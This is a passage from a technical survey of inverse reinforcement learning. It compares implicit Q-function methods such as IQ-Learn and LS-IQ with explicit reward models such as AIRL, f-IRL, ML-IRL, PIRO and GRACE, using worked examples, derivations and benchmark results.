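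Step 4 has a flaw when the dynamics are random. The derivation squares an average over possible next states, but the program squares an estimate from one observed next state. Kang shows that squaring one-sample estimates adds, on average, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$. This extra term depends on $Q$, so it shifts the solution. It is zero when each action has only one outcome.

When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the soft value is an integral over all possible actions, which usually takes too much computation to evaluate. Garg and colleagues therefore train a second network as the policy, using the policy update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the policy fixed and improves $Q$ on the objective above, using sampled actions to estimate $V^{\pi}$. The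 second holds $Q$ fixed and adjusts the policy to increase $Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ on average, which brings the policy closer to the softmax of $Q$.

So on most robotics tasks, IQ-Learn again trains two networks in alternation. Garg and colleagues argue that this is not adversarial training, because the policy step always reduces the distance to the softmax of $Q$. An adversarial step would follow the slope of the game's objective, which can point away from the softmax wherever $\varphi$ is decreasing. Their convergence argument assumes enough policy steps for each Q-function, which idealises what the program does.

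Once training ends, the reward for a transition takes one subtraction:

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

Only the average of this over next states is the reward $r(s,a)$. Suppose taking the highway has a soft Q-value of 2 for the taxi driver and leads with equal probability to a state worth 3 or a state worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives −0.7 for the first transition and 1.1 for the second, so the reward is 0.2. The worse outcome gets the higher number because the formula subtracts the discounted value of the next state. Reading these numbers as rewards for individual transitions would therefore suggest that the driver likes bad outcomes.

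### How the penalty selects a reward

The cancellation behind step 5 also applies to the expert's own trajectories. Using it to replace the starting-state term gives the offline objective in a more familiar form:

$$\max_{Q}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$. The first term is behavioural cloning, and the second is the squared implied reward. Garg and colleagues point out that conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data with known rewards, has the same objective when all rewards are set to zero.

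Shaping leaves the first term unchanged, so the penalty alone determines which of the rewards that fit is selected. Kang describes this as a preference rather than identification, because the data do not favour the reward with the smallest squares. A normalisation would add information about the expert.

The optimum has a simple formula. For each state and action that the expert visits,

$$r(s,a) = 2\alpha\left(1 - \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a)}\right).$$

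The reward is positive where the learner goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, every reward would be zero. But a softmax agent with zero reward picks all its actions equally often, so a perfect match is impossible unless the expert does the same. Otherwise, a slight mismatch always remains, and the recovered reward is that mismatch scaled up.

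The two-state world makes this concrete. Let the expert start in A or B with equal chance, and make the penalty very weak. The method then returns the fitting reward with the smallest average square under the expert's visits:

| State | Action | True reward | Log-policy reward | Reward under a weak chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.974 | −0.36 |
| A | move | 0 | −0.474 | 0.04 |
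| B | stay | 1 | −0.474 | 0.24 |
| B | move | 1 | −0.974 | −0.17 |

This reward has a correlation of 0.43 with the true one, compared with zero for the log-policy reward. It is correctly higher on average in B than in A, but it wrongly differs between the two actions in each state. Spreading the reward over both the state and the action keeps the squared rewards small. At $\alpha = 100$, the reward of 0.24 for staying in B corresponds to the learner staying there only about 0.12% less often than the expert.

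A strong penalty also makes the policy worse. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner goes to B about 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the expert. A weak penalty keeps the policy close to the expert's, but a user who cares about the reward has no obvious way to set $\alpha$ from the demonstrations.

Other penalties correspond to other divergences and therefore give different rewards. Limiting the size of the reward corresponds to the total variation distance, and limiting how sharply it can change corresponds to the Wasserstein distance. The next table applies Garg and colleagues' formulas for several divergences, with $\alpha = 1$ for chi-squared. Each column shows how often the learner visits a state and action compared with the expert.

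| Divergence | Half as often | Equally often | Twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.41 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.41 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Forward KL | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

For small mismatches, all five agree apart from a scale factor and a constant. The choice matters most where the learner imitates badly or the expert rarely goes. There, the chi-squared reward can fall without limit, while the Jensen–Shannon reward never drops below −0.69. Garg and colleagues compared several of these on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with one demonstration and ten repeats. Chi-squared, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon produced similarly good policies, but a standard form of KL did worse.

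On the simulated robot Hopper, Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true episode rewards, far above the 0.43 in the toy world. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Hopper correlation is computed from totals over whole episodes, where shaping terms largely cancel. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on the dynamics, which prevents its straightforward use in reward transfer.

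### Methods that fix the rewards in advance

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, is simpler still. It assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated transition and 0 to every transition the learner generates, then runs ordinary soft Q-learning on both. This encourages the learner to return to demonstrated states after a mistake, where the rewarded transitions are, without having to infer a reward function.

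Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-step task. The one demonstration never visits a certain state, but the expert's first action sends the learner there half the time. Behavioural cloning has no example to copy in that state and scores 54 out of 100. SQIL and the online version of IQ-Learn learn from their own experience which action leads back, and score 100.

Once a SQIL learner becomes good, its transitions look just like the expert's, but they still receive a reward of 0 while the expert's receive 1. Garg and colleagues argue that the reward for the same action then depends on which sample the program draws, so the method has no fixed point and can become unstable near the end of training.

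Garg and colleagues, who developed a rival method, criticise ValueDICE on different grounds. ValueDICE, by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, also expresses the reward through a Q-function, and it minimises the reverse KL divergence. Its objective contains the logarithm of an average, and estimating it from a small batch gives a biased result. Garg and colleagues remove the bias by rewriting the divergence without that logarithm. On LunarLander, however, the corrected form performed about as well as the original, so the bias may matter little there. They also object that ValueDICE updates its policy adversarially.

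Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, found that IQ-Learn's code differs from its theory on continuous control tasks, where it penalises squared rewards on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. This works much better in practice, but the derivation above doesn't cover it. The policy player could ignore a penalty on expert data alone, but it can change a penalty on its own data by visiting different states and actions, so the softmax of $Q$ is no longer exactly the best response.

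Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what the modified penalty does. With equal weight on the two sources and a penalty of strength $c$, the optimal reward is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho^{\pi}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

This reward always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. If the learner visits a state and action ten times as often as the expert, the original formula gives a reward of $-18\alpha$, and the new one gives $-0.82/c$. For states and actions the expert never visits, the original reward has no lower limit, which helps explain why training was unstable without the change.

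Completing the square also shows that maximising the modified objective over $Q$ is equivalent to pulling the implied reward towards $1/c$ on expert transitions and towards $-1/c$ on the learner's. Since the implied reward is $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, this means minimising the squared Bellman error with two fixed rewards, which is very close to what SQIL does. The result gives a theoretical basis for SQIL's practice of rewarding samples by their source. A state-action pair that appears in both data sets gets an average of the two targets, and this average changes smoothly as the learner improves.

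The same analysis exposed a mistake in how IQ-Learn treats the end of an episode. The code gives terminal states a value of zero, so a learner can gain by ending the episode early if the rewards elsewhere are mostly negative, or by prolonging it if they are mostly positive. LS-IQ treats the terminal state as one where the agent stays forever, collecting the fixed reward for its data source at every step. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner that crashes gets a terminal value of −100 instead of 0. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a task where a point must reach a green area and the episode ends if it enters a red one. The expert never enters the red area, so the demonstrations contain no examples of this. The learner reached the goal consistently only with the new treatment.

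LS-IQ also replaces the Q-value target for every expert transition with a constant, the return from earning a reward of $1/c$ forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues say they can justify this only intuitively, but it improved performance significantly in their experiments. The extra networks they added to make the policy update theoretically correct had little effect. LS-IQ gains stability as an imitation method partly by discarding distinctions among the expert's actions, which is a drawback for someone who wants the reward. If every demonstrated action has the same Q-value, and that value is also the soft value of each demonstrated state, then every demonstrated action has the same implied reward.

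In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) object to fixed targets because such targets treat all tasks alike. Their method uses separate targets for expert and learner data, and moves each towards the current average implied reward on that data. This mainly penalises variation around the average rather than the size of the reward. RIZE also learns the whole distribution of future returns and uses its mean as the Q-value.

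Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested partial versions of the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with three demonstrations. Using a moving target only for expert data worked better than using one only for learner data, but neither version reliably reached the expert's level, and both got worse as training continued. With ten demonstrations, the full method's implied rewards for expert and learner settled at similar values on several tasks. As imitation improves, the two data sets become harder to tell apart, so a method that builds its reward from their differences has less information to use.

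Some recordings, such as a film of a person walking, don't include the expert's actions. IQ-Learn can substitute actions drawn from its current policy in the states the expert visited, but Al-Hafez and colleagues found that this performed poorly on standard benchmarks. They instead trained a model on the learner's own experience to predict which action leads from one state to the next, and used it to fill in the expert's missing actions. With these predicted actions, LS-IQ performed about as well as it did with the recorded ones. The predictions could be wrong where the learner's states differ greatly from the expert's, but this caused no serious problems in their tests.

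### A drone that learned from a planner

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used LS-IQ to fly a drone between trees at high speed. The policy receives a 64-by-64 depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the goal direction, and outputs ten waypoints a tenth of a second apart. The expert was a planning program with access to the full map, which the drone doesn't have in flight. The planner supplied about 100,000 short trajectories from 600 simulated maps, and the learner added its own flights in the simulator.

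Terminal states were the main difficulty. An episode ends when the drone reaches its goal or hits something, and at high speed both happen often. The original LS-IQ setup gave terminal states a reward of 2 for expert data and −2 for learner data. Kim and colleagues found that the high reward made training unstable, because the agent could collect it while dangerously close to obstacles. They lowered the upper value from 2 to 0 and computed terminal values directly instead of having the network estimate them from its own predictions.

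To measure the effect, they compared RAPID with an LS-IQ model that had the same network and settings but the original treatment of terminal states. In a simulated forest with one tree per 25 square metres, RAPID flew 40.2 metres on average over 30 trials, and LS-IQ flew 19.4. With one tree per 80 square metres, the averages were 64.1 and 40.4. The two changes were made together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that a detail absent from IQ-Learn's derivation can greatly affect the result.

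The trained policy then flew a real drone without further training, at an average of 7 metres per second and a top speed of 8.8. The fastest flight was through a dense stand of trees about two metres apart. In some cases the drone slowed down before an obstacle, even though the expert data had a constant speed of 7 metres per second. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method had captured the intention to avoid collisions. But they had chosen the terminal rewards by hand with collisions in mind, so the slowing may come partly from those rewards rather than from the demonstrations.

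RAPID is good evidence that an implicit method can produce a policy that works outside a simulator. It is weaker evidence about the recovered reward, because the drone uses only the policy to fly. The policy processes one image at a time and keeps no memory of obstacles the drone has passed, so a large wall can trap the drone.

### The reward away from the demonstrations

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more basic objection. They study medical decisions, where testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unethical and researchers want to know what the doctors were aiming for. They argue that in this offline setting, an implicit reward can be computed only at points in the demonstrations, and only approximately. They say it might improve the policy but would not really help with interpretation.

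This is because calculating the reward requires the average value of the next state as well as $Q(s,a)$. A trained network will output $Q(s,a)$ for any state and action, but the recordings contain only one next state for each action the doctor took and none for the treatments the doctor didn't choose. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs next states, and suggest sampling them from the environment or from a model of the dynamics. This solves the problem for a robot in a simulator, but a hospital would have to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, and errors in that model would carry through into the reward.

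An easier remedy for part of the problem is to train a second network to predict $V(s')$ from $s$ and $a$ by ordinary regression on the recorded transitions. Kang shows that subtracting the discounted prediction from $Q(s,a)$ gives a reward without a model of the dynamics. This averages out the randomness in individual next states and lets a program evaluate the reward at any state and action. Garg and colleagues similarly suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished Q-function.

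Neither remedy adds information about actions the expert never took. The Q-values for those actions are extrapolated without examples, and so are the predictions of $V(s')$. A separate reward network also has to extrapolate beyond its data, so the strongest form of the objection applies to explicit methods too. But the implicit reward is more sensitive to these errors because it is the difference between two larger numbers. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of around 1 add up to values of around 100, so a 1% error in either number can be as large as the reward.

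Chan and van der Schaar's own method, AVRIL, keeps the Q-function but adds a second network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. Training fits the Q-function to the expert's actions while keeping the reward implied by successive Q-values likely under the second network's distribution. The second network can then estimate a reward without a next state. Its variance is meant to show where in the state space the demonstrations offer little evidence, which IQ-Learn's single number can't show.

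## The case for explicit recovery: a separate reward model

AVRIL adds a reward network to a Q-function. Explicit methods start from the reward network and train a policy to maximise its output. The designer chooses whether the reward is a function of the state and action, a function of the state alone, a weighted sum of named features, or a short computer program. Anyone can then use the finished reward to train a new agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

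Training is the hard part, and explicit methods differ mainly in how they avoid the double loop of the original maximum-entropy procedure.

### AIRL: a reward inside a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon, trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. The learner earns reward for fooling it. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so nothing usable as a reward is left. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator to fix this. Their method, AIRL, uses

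$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability that the expert produced the pair. The learner's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ goes straight into the formula, so training only has to find $f$. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its trajectories.
2. Adjust $f$ by logistic regression, so that $D$ is high on expert data and low on the learner's.
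3. Improve the policy, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Averaged over the policy's actions, the second term is the policy's entropy, so step 3 is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward.

If the learner ends up matching the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and $f$ must equal $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. That is the log-policy reward, which contains only the cloned policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts with separate parameters:

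$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward and $h$ is a shaping term. The shaping term can account for the part of the expert's preference that comes from looking ahead, so that $g$ represents only each state's own reward. In the two-state world, $g$ is 0 in A and 1 in B, and $h$ equals the soft values, 1.948 and 2.948. For the step from A to B, $f$ is then $0 + 0.5 \times 2.948 - 1.948 = -0.474$, the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that step, 0.622. The other three transitions match as well. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

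### When a state-only reward is recoverable

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, training finds the optimal $f$, each action has a single outcome, and the dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Without the links, demonstrations can fail to reveal part of the reward. Suppose a cab on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. From a white square it can reach only black ones, and from a black square only white ones, so squares of the same colour are all linked, but no white square is linked to a black one. The cab spends every second step on black whatever it does, so a bonus for black squares would never change its behaviour, and no demonstration could reveal the bonus.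 Allowing the cab to wait on just one square would link the whole board, because from that square it could either stay or move to a neighbour of the other colour.

The assumption that each action has only one outcome also matters. Fu and colleagues leave it out of a companion theorem, which says that any state-only reward that reproduces the behaviour in one linked environment will work under all dynamics. The theorem fails in Kim, Shiragur and colleagues' environment, where every action leads to a uniformly random state. All the states are linked, but every state-only reward reproduces the behaviour. The proof relies on the claim that if the average shaping is the same for every action, the shaping is the same at every possible next state, which follows only if each action has one outcome.

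State-only AIRL can often recover the reward even when the dynamics are random, though. In one test, Fu and colleagues drew random transition probabilities for 16 states and four actions, with a reward of 1 in one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward. A state-only reward can include shaping only if the expected shaping term is equal across all four actions in every state. That requirement gives 48 equations on the 16 values of the shaping potential, one per state, and with randomly drawn dynamics only a constant potential satisfies them.

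Leaving actions out of the reward assumes that the expert cares only about states, which can be wrong. Taxi drivers, for example, care about turns as well as roads. If the two-state expert is also penalized for moving, it chooses B less often from A than from B, but under any state-only reward it would choose B with the same probability from both. This mistake can at least show up in the data, whereas a reward that can depend on actions can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

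Restricting the reward to states can also hurt imitation. With 50 demonstrations of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,811 for the expert. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, the two versions scored within 2% of each other.

AIRL's final reward can also be hard to reuse because the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current learner. It can lose the penalties that drove earlier policies away from bad behaviour, so a new agent trained from scratch may fall into that behaviour. Fu and colleagues kept learner samples from the previous 20 rounds in the training data, but say this only partly solves the problem.

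The derivation also holds only if the current policy is already optimal for the current $f$, which it usually isn't during training. Otherwise, logistic regression doesn't follow the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood.

### f-IRL: matching the states the expert visits

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, do without a discriminator-shaped reward. They take a state-only reward $r_\theta(s)$, consider the policy that is best for it, and measure how far that policy's distribution of visited states, $\rho_\theta$, lies from the expert's, $\rho_E$. The reward affects the visits only through the policy, so it might seem that a program would have to differentiate through a whole reinforcement learning run. Ni and colleagues derive a formula that makes this unnecessary:

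$$\nabla_\theta D_f = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left(\sum_t h_f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\right),\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right).$$

Here $D_f$ is the chosen divergence, $T$ is the trajectory length, and $h_f(u) = f(u) - u f'(u)$. The function $f$ now defines the divergence. For the forward KL divergence, $h_f(u) = -u$. In the taxi example, suppose the simulated drivers visit some roads too rarely, and trips through those roads tend to cover more interstate miles. A step that reduces the divergence then raises the weight on interstate miles.

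The program repeatedly improves the policy under the current reward, estimates the ratio of the two visit distributions, and adjusts the reward. It needs no shaping network and no record of the expert's actions. The learned reward is a fixed function of the state and can be used to train a new policy from scratch. The formula assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model has the same limitation.

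Matching state visits doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that different policies with identical state visits are easy to construct. For example, a cab that always circles a block clockwise visits each street as often as one that always circles it anticlockwise. A learner judged only on how often it visits each street could pick a direction at random and match either cab perfectly.

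### ML-IRL: one policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, return to the likelihood of the expert's actions. Their method, ML-IRL, maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is itself the solution of a second problem:

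$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ is the policy's entropy in state $s$. The outer problem optimizes over rewards, and the inner problem determines the policy for each reward.

The gradient is simpler than this nesting suggests. For a softmax policy, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and the soft Bellman equation replaces $Q$ with the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. Along a trajectory, each of these next-state values cancels against the $V$ subtracted one step later. What remains is

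$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V_\theta(s_0)].$$

A small change in $\theta$ affects the soft value $V_\theta(s_0)$ directly through the rewards and indirectly through the policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order because the policy already maximizes the soft value. So the gradient is the expected discounted sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ under the expert's policy minus the same sum under $\pi_\theta$, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

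The second sum calls for trajectories from $\pi_\theta$, the exact solution of the inner problem. ML-IRL uses a policy that is only partly trained instead. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy to the softmax of that Q-function.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and subtract the learner's sum from the expert's.
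5. Move $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

Step 2 happens once per round, so there is no inner loop. But the policy can lag behind the reward, and step 4 then compares the expert with the wrong learner. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by changing the reward slowly. With a fixed reward, one policy step multiplies the largest error in the soft Q-values by at most $\gamma$. Each reward step adds error in proportion to the step's size. If every reward step adds the same error, the total settles at no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount, which is 10 times at a discount of 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. Smaller reward steps therefore keep the policy close to the one the gradient requires.

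Zeng and colleagues set the step size to $\alpha_0/K^{\sigma}$, where $K$ is the planned number of rounds. Their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term of order $K^{-\sigma}$, which includes the error from the lagging policy, and a term of order $K^{-1+\sigma}$, which reflects the slow progress made when steps are too small. The two terms balance at $\sigma = 1/2$, which gives a convergence rate of $K^{-1/2}$. Halving the average squared gradient then takes about four times as many rounds.

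This guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where small changes in the reward no longer improve the likelihood. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. In that case, Zeng and colleagues also prove that their problem and maximum-entropy IRL are duals with the same optimal value. A global maximum may still not be the true reward, because some sets of features can also represent the log-policy reward.

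To restrict ML-IRL to state-only rewards, the designer only has to leave the action out of $r_\theta$. The gradient then uses only the states in each trajectory, so the method also works on recordings without actions. LS-IQ, by contrast, had to train a separate model to predict the missing actions.

### Neural rewards and fixed recordings

The rate above assumes that step 1 computes the soft Q-function exactly. In practice, Zeng and colleagues replace steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, to which the proof doesn't apply. They also have no global guarantee for rewards computed by neural networks.

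*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses both gaps for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. One version of its algorithm adds one more Q-learning update each round. It converges at a rate of $K^{-1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds, but the total number of updates grows with the square of $K$. The single-loop version makes one Q-learning update per round, and its rate falls to $K^{-1/8}$. At that rate, halving the average squared gradient takes 256 times as many rounds.

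The weights of a very wide network change little during training, so its output is nearly linear in them. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the objective is concave in the reward's weights up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$, where $m$ is the network's width. As $m$ grows without limit, a stationary point becomes a global optimum. The networks in their experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the experiments didn't approach this limit.

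Zhang and colleagues also say that their algorithm can recover the true reward. Their supporting result assumes that the true reward of one action is already known, which is a normalisation. It then bounds the gap in likelihood between the learned reward and the true one. Shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged, so identifying the reward depends on the normalisation.

ML-IRL needs to run its policy in the environment, which rules out uses such as the medical decisions that Chan and van der Schaar study. Offline ML-IRL, which Zeng, Li and colleagues published in 2023, instead learns a model of the dynamics from a fixed set of recorded transitions. It then alternates the policy and reward steps inside that model and penalizes the policy for entering regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues contrast this with CLARE, a related method that makes the reward, rather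 than the policy, conservative.

The penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the model, but it can also distort the reward. The learner maximises the reward minus the penalty, so if the model is uncertain in places the expert often visited, the learned reward has to rise there to cancel the penalty. The recordings therefore need to provide good coverage of the parts of the environment the expert visits.

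### One likelihood, two sets of parameters

Chen and colleagues argue that implicit and explicit methods have the same underlying aim. ML-IRL maximises the expert's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state. Replacing $r_\theta$ in that expression with $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ gives

$$\ell(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi_E}}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)].$$

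IQ-Learn and SQIL maximise versions of this likelihood with an added penalty. Under fixed dynamics, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function and vice versa, so searching over soft Q-functions covers the same rewards as searching over rewards directly, if there are no penalties or restrictions. Both searches then reach the same maximum likelihood, and neither can identify more about the reward than the other.

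The choice of parameters determines which quantities are easy to compute and which restrictions are easy to impose. An explicit method gets the reward directly from a network but needs reinforcement learning to get the Q-function. An implicit method gets the Q-function directly but has to average over next states to get the reward. Making an implicit reward state-only requires $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ to be equal for every action in a state, a constraint that involves the dynamics.

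This qualifies one of Zeng and colleagues' criticisms of IQ-Learn. They say its reward is inaccurate partly because its Q-function doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. But that equation defines the implicit reward, so only estimation errors can make the Q-function and reward violate it. Their other criticism, that the implicit reward depends heavily on the dynamics of the training environment, is better founded, and Garg and colleagues concede it.

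Chen and colleagues extend the shared view to f-IRL, saying that with a state-only reward and the KL divergence, f-IRL's gradient is proportional to the likelihood gradient. This is true for one-step trajectories but not in general. Suppose three routes lead from a starting point: two steps in state 1, one step in state 1 and then one in state 2, or two steps in state 3. The learner takes each route a third of the time, and the expert always takes the second. The learner and the expert both average one step in state 1, so the likelihood gradient doesn't change that state's reward and raises only state 2's. The f-IRL formula raises both by the same amount, because trips through state 1 often continue to state 2. Both methods stop changing the reward when the learner's visits match the expert's, but they can change it differently before then.

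A separate reward model requires an extra network. On robotics tasks, ML-IRL trains a reward network as well as the Q-function and policy that IQ-Learn also trains. But the user can restrict the reward before training and reuse it afterwards. Fu and colleagues restricted the reward to depend only on the state, then used it to retrain a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs.

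### PIRO: limiting each change of the reward

Instability is a more serious objection to a separate reward model than the extra network. If the reward changes too quickly, the policy can't adapt before it changes again. Chen and colleagues limit the size of each reward update to try to make every update increase the likelihood of the demonstrations.

Suppose the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is exactly optimal for the reward $r_{\text{old}}$. Freezing the policy and changing only the reward gives an approximate likelihood $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, the imitation gap between the expert and the frozen learner. It is correct at the old reward and has the right slope there. Further away it is too optimistic, because a real learner would respond to the new reward and earn more. Chen and colleagues bound the error:

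$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ \geq\ \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \max_{s,a}\,|r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)|.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the discount, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. At the old reward, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the two sides are equal. The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the old likelihood, and the likelihood at the reward that attains it is at least as large as that maximum. If we solve for the new optimal policy after each update and repeat, the likelihood never falls.

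The argument is valid, but the likelihood never falls because, with this $C$, the best update always leaves the reward unchanged. The expert's and the learner's occupancy measures each sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if the largest change to any reward is $\varepsilon$, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can rise by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is larger than $2|\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so it outweighs the gain. In the two-state world, with rewards of at most 1, the gain is at most $4\varepsilon$ and the penalty is about $210\varepsilon$. At a discount of 0.99, $C$ is about a billion.

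Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large, which makes the updates excessively small, and say that gradient steps can't rigorously ensure an improvement. But Zeng and colleagues had already shown that, under their assumptions, the gradient of the likelihood changes by at most a constant $L_c$ per unit change in the parameters. A step along the exact gradient therefore raises the likelihood whenever the step size is below $2/L_c$ and the gradient isn't zero. This guarantee also requires solving for the policy exactly, but it does let the reward change.

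The practical algorithm, PIRO, relaxes the theory in several ways:

- An adjustable coefficient $\mu$ replaces $C$. If the reward changes by much more than a chosen target, the program increases $\mu$, and if it changes by much less, the program reduces it.
- The square root of the summed squared reward changes on sampled data replaces the largest change anywhere, because gradient methods need a smooth penalty.
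- Several rounds of soft actor-critic replace the exact policy.
- Several gradient steps on the reward replace the exact maximisation.

With one policy round, one reward step and $\mu = 0$, PIRO reduces to ML-IRL. It is best understood as ML-IRL with more computation per round and a term that slows changes to the reward.

The evidence for PIRO's stability is therefore experimental. Chen and colleagues report steadier learning than ML-IRL on most of nine simulated robotics tasks, although PIRO still fluctuated in the mazes. Results changed little when they varied the target between 0.1 and 1. They also retrained an agent on a recovered reward after adding wind to LunarLander. PIRO adds both the brake and the extra steps, so comparing it only with ML-IRL can't show which one made learning steadier. Chen and colleagues note that overall stability still depends on the policy optimiser.

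### GRACE: a reward written as code

The weights of a reward network are no easier to read than those of a Q-network. A user can plot the network's output over a small grid but can't easily check what it rewards in a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python function of the state.

The language model first receives states from expert and random trajectories and writes a set of candidate reward functions. Code has no useful gradient, so an evolutionary search improves the candidates. Each candidate's score is based on AIRL's discriminator objective and is higher when the function separates expert states from the others. The search favours high-scoring functions and prompts the language model to correct them, given their source code and states they scored badly. It keeps the best functions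 and repeats. If necessary, a policy then trains on the best reward function, and its trajectories are added to the negative examples, where they can reveal loopholes in the code.

Sapora and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, without giving the language model a description of the environment. The table shows average returns over five runs. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained on the true reward as a reference.

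| Task | PPO, true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The code rewards produced good policies on all four robots. GRACE's advantage on Walker was well within the variation between runs, but both versions of GRACE clearly beat AIRL on Ant. On Humanoid, which has the most complex state, both did worse than AIRL and GAIL. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long arrays of numbers. Recovering each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

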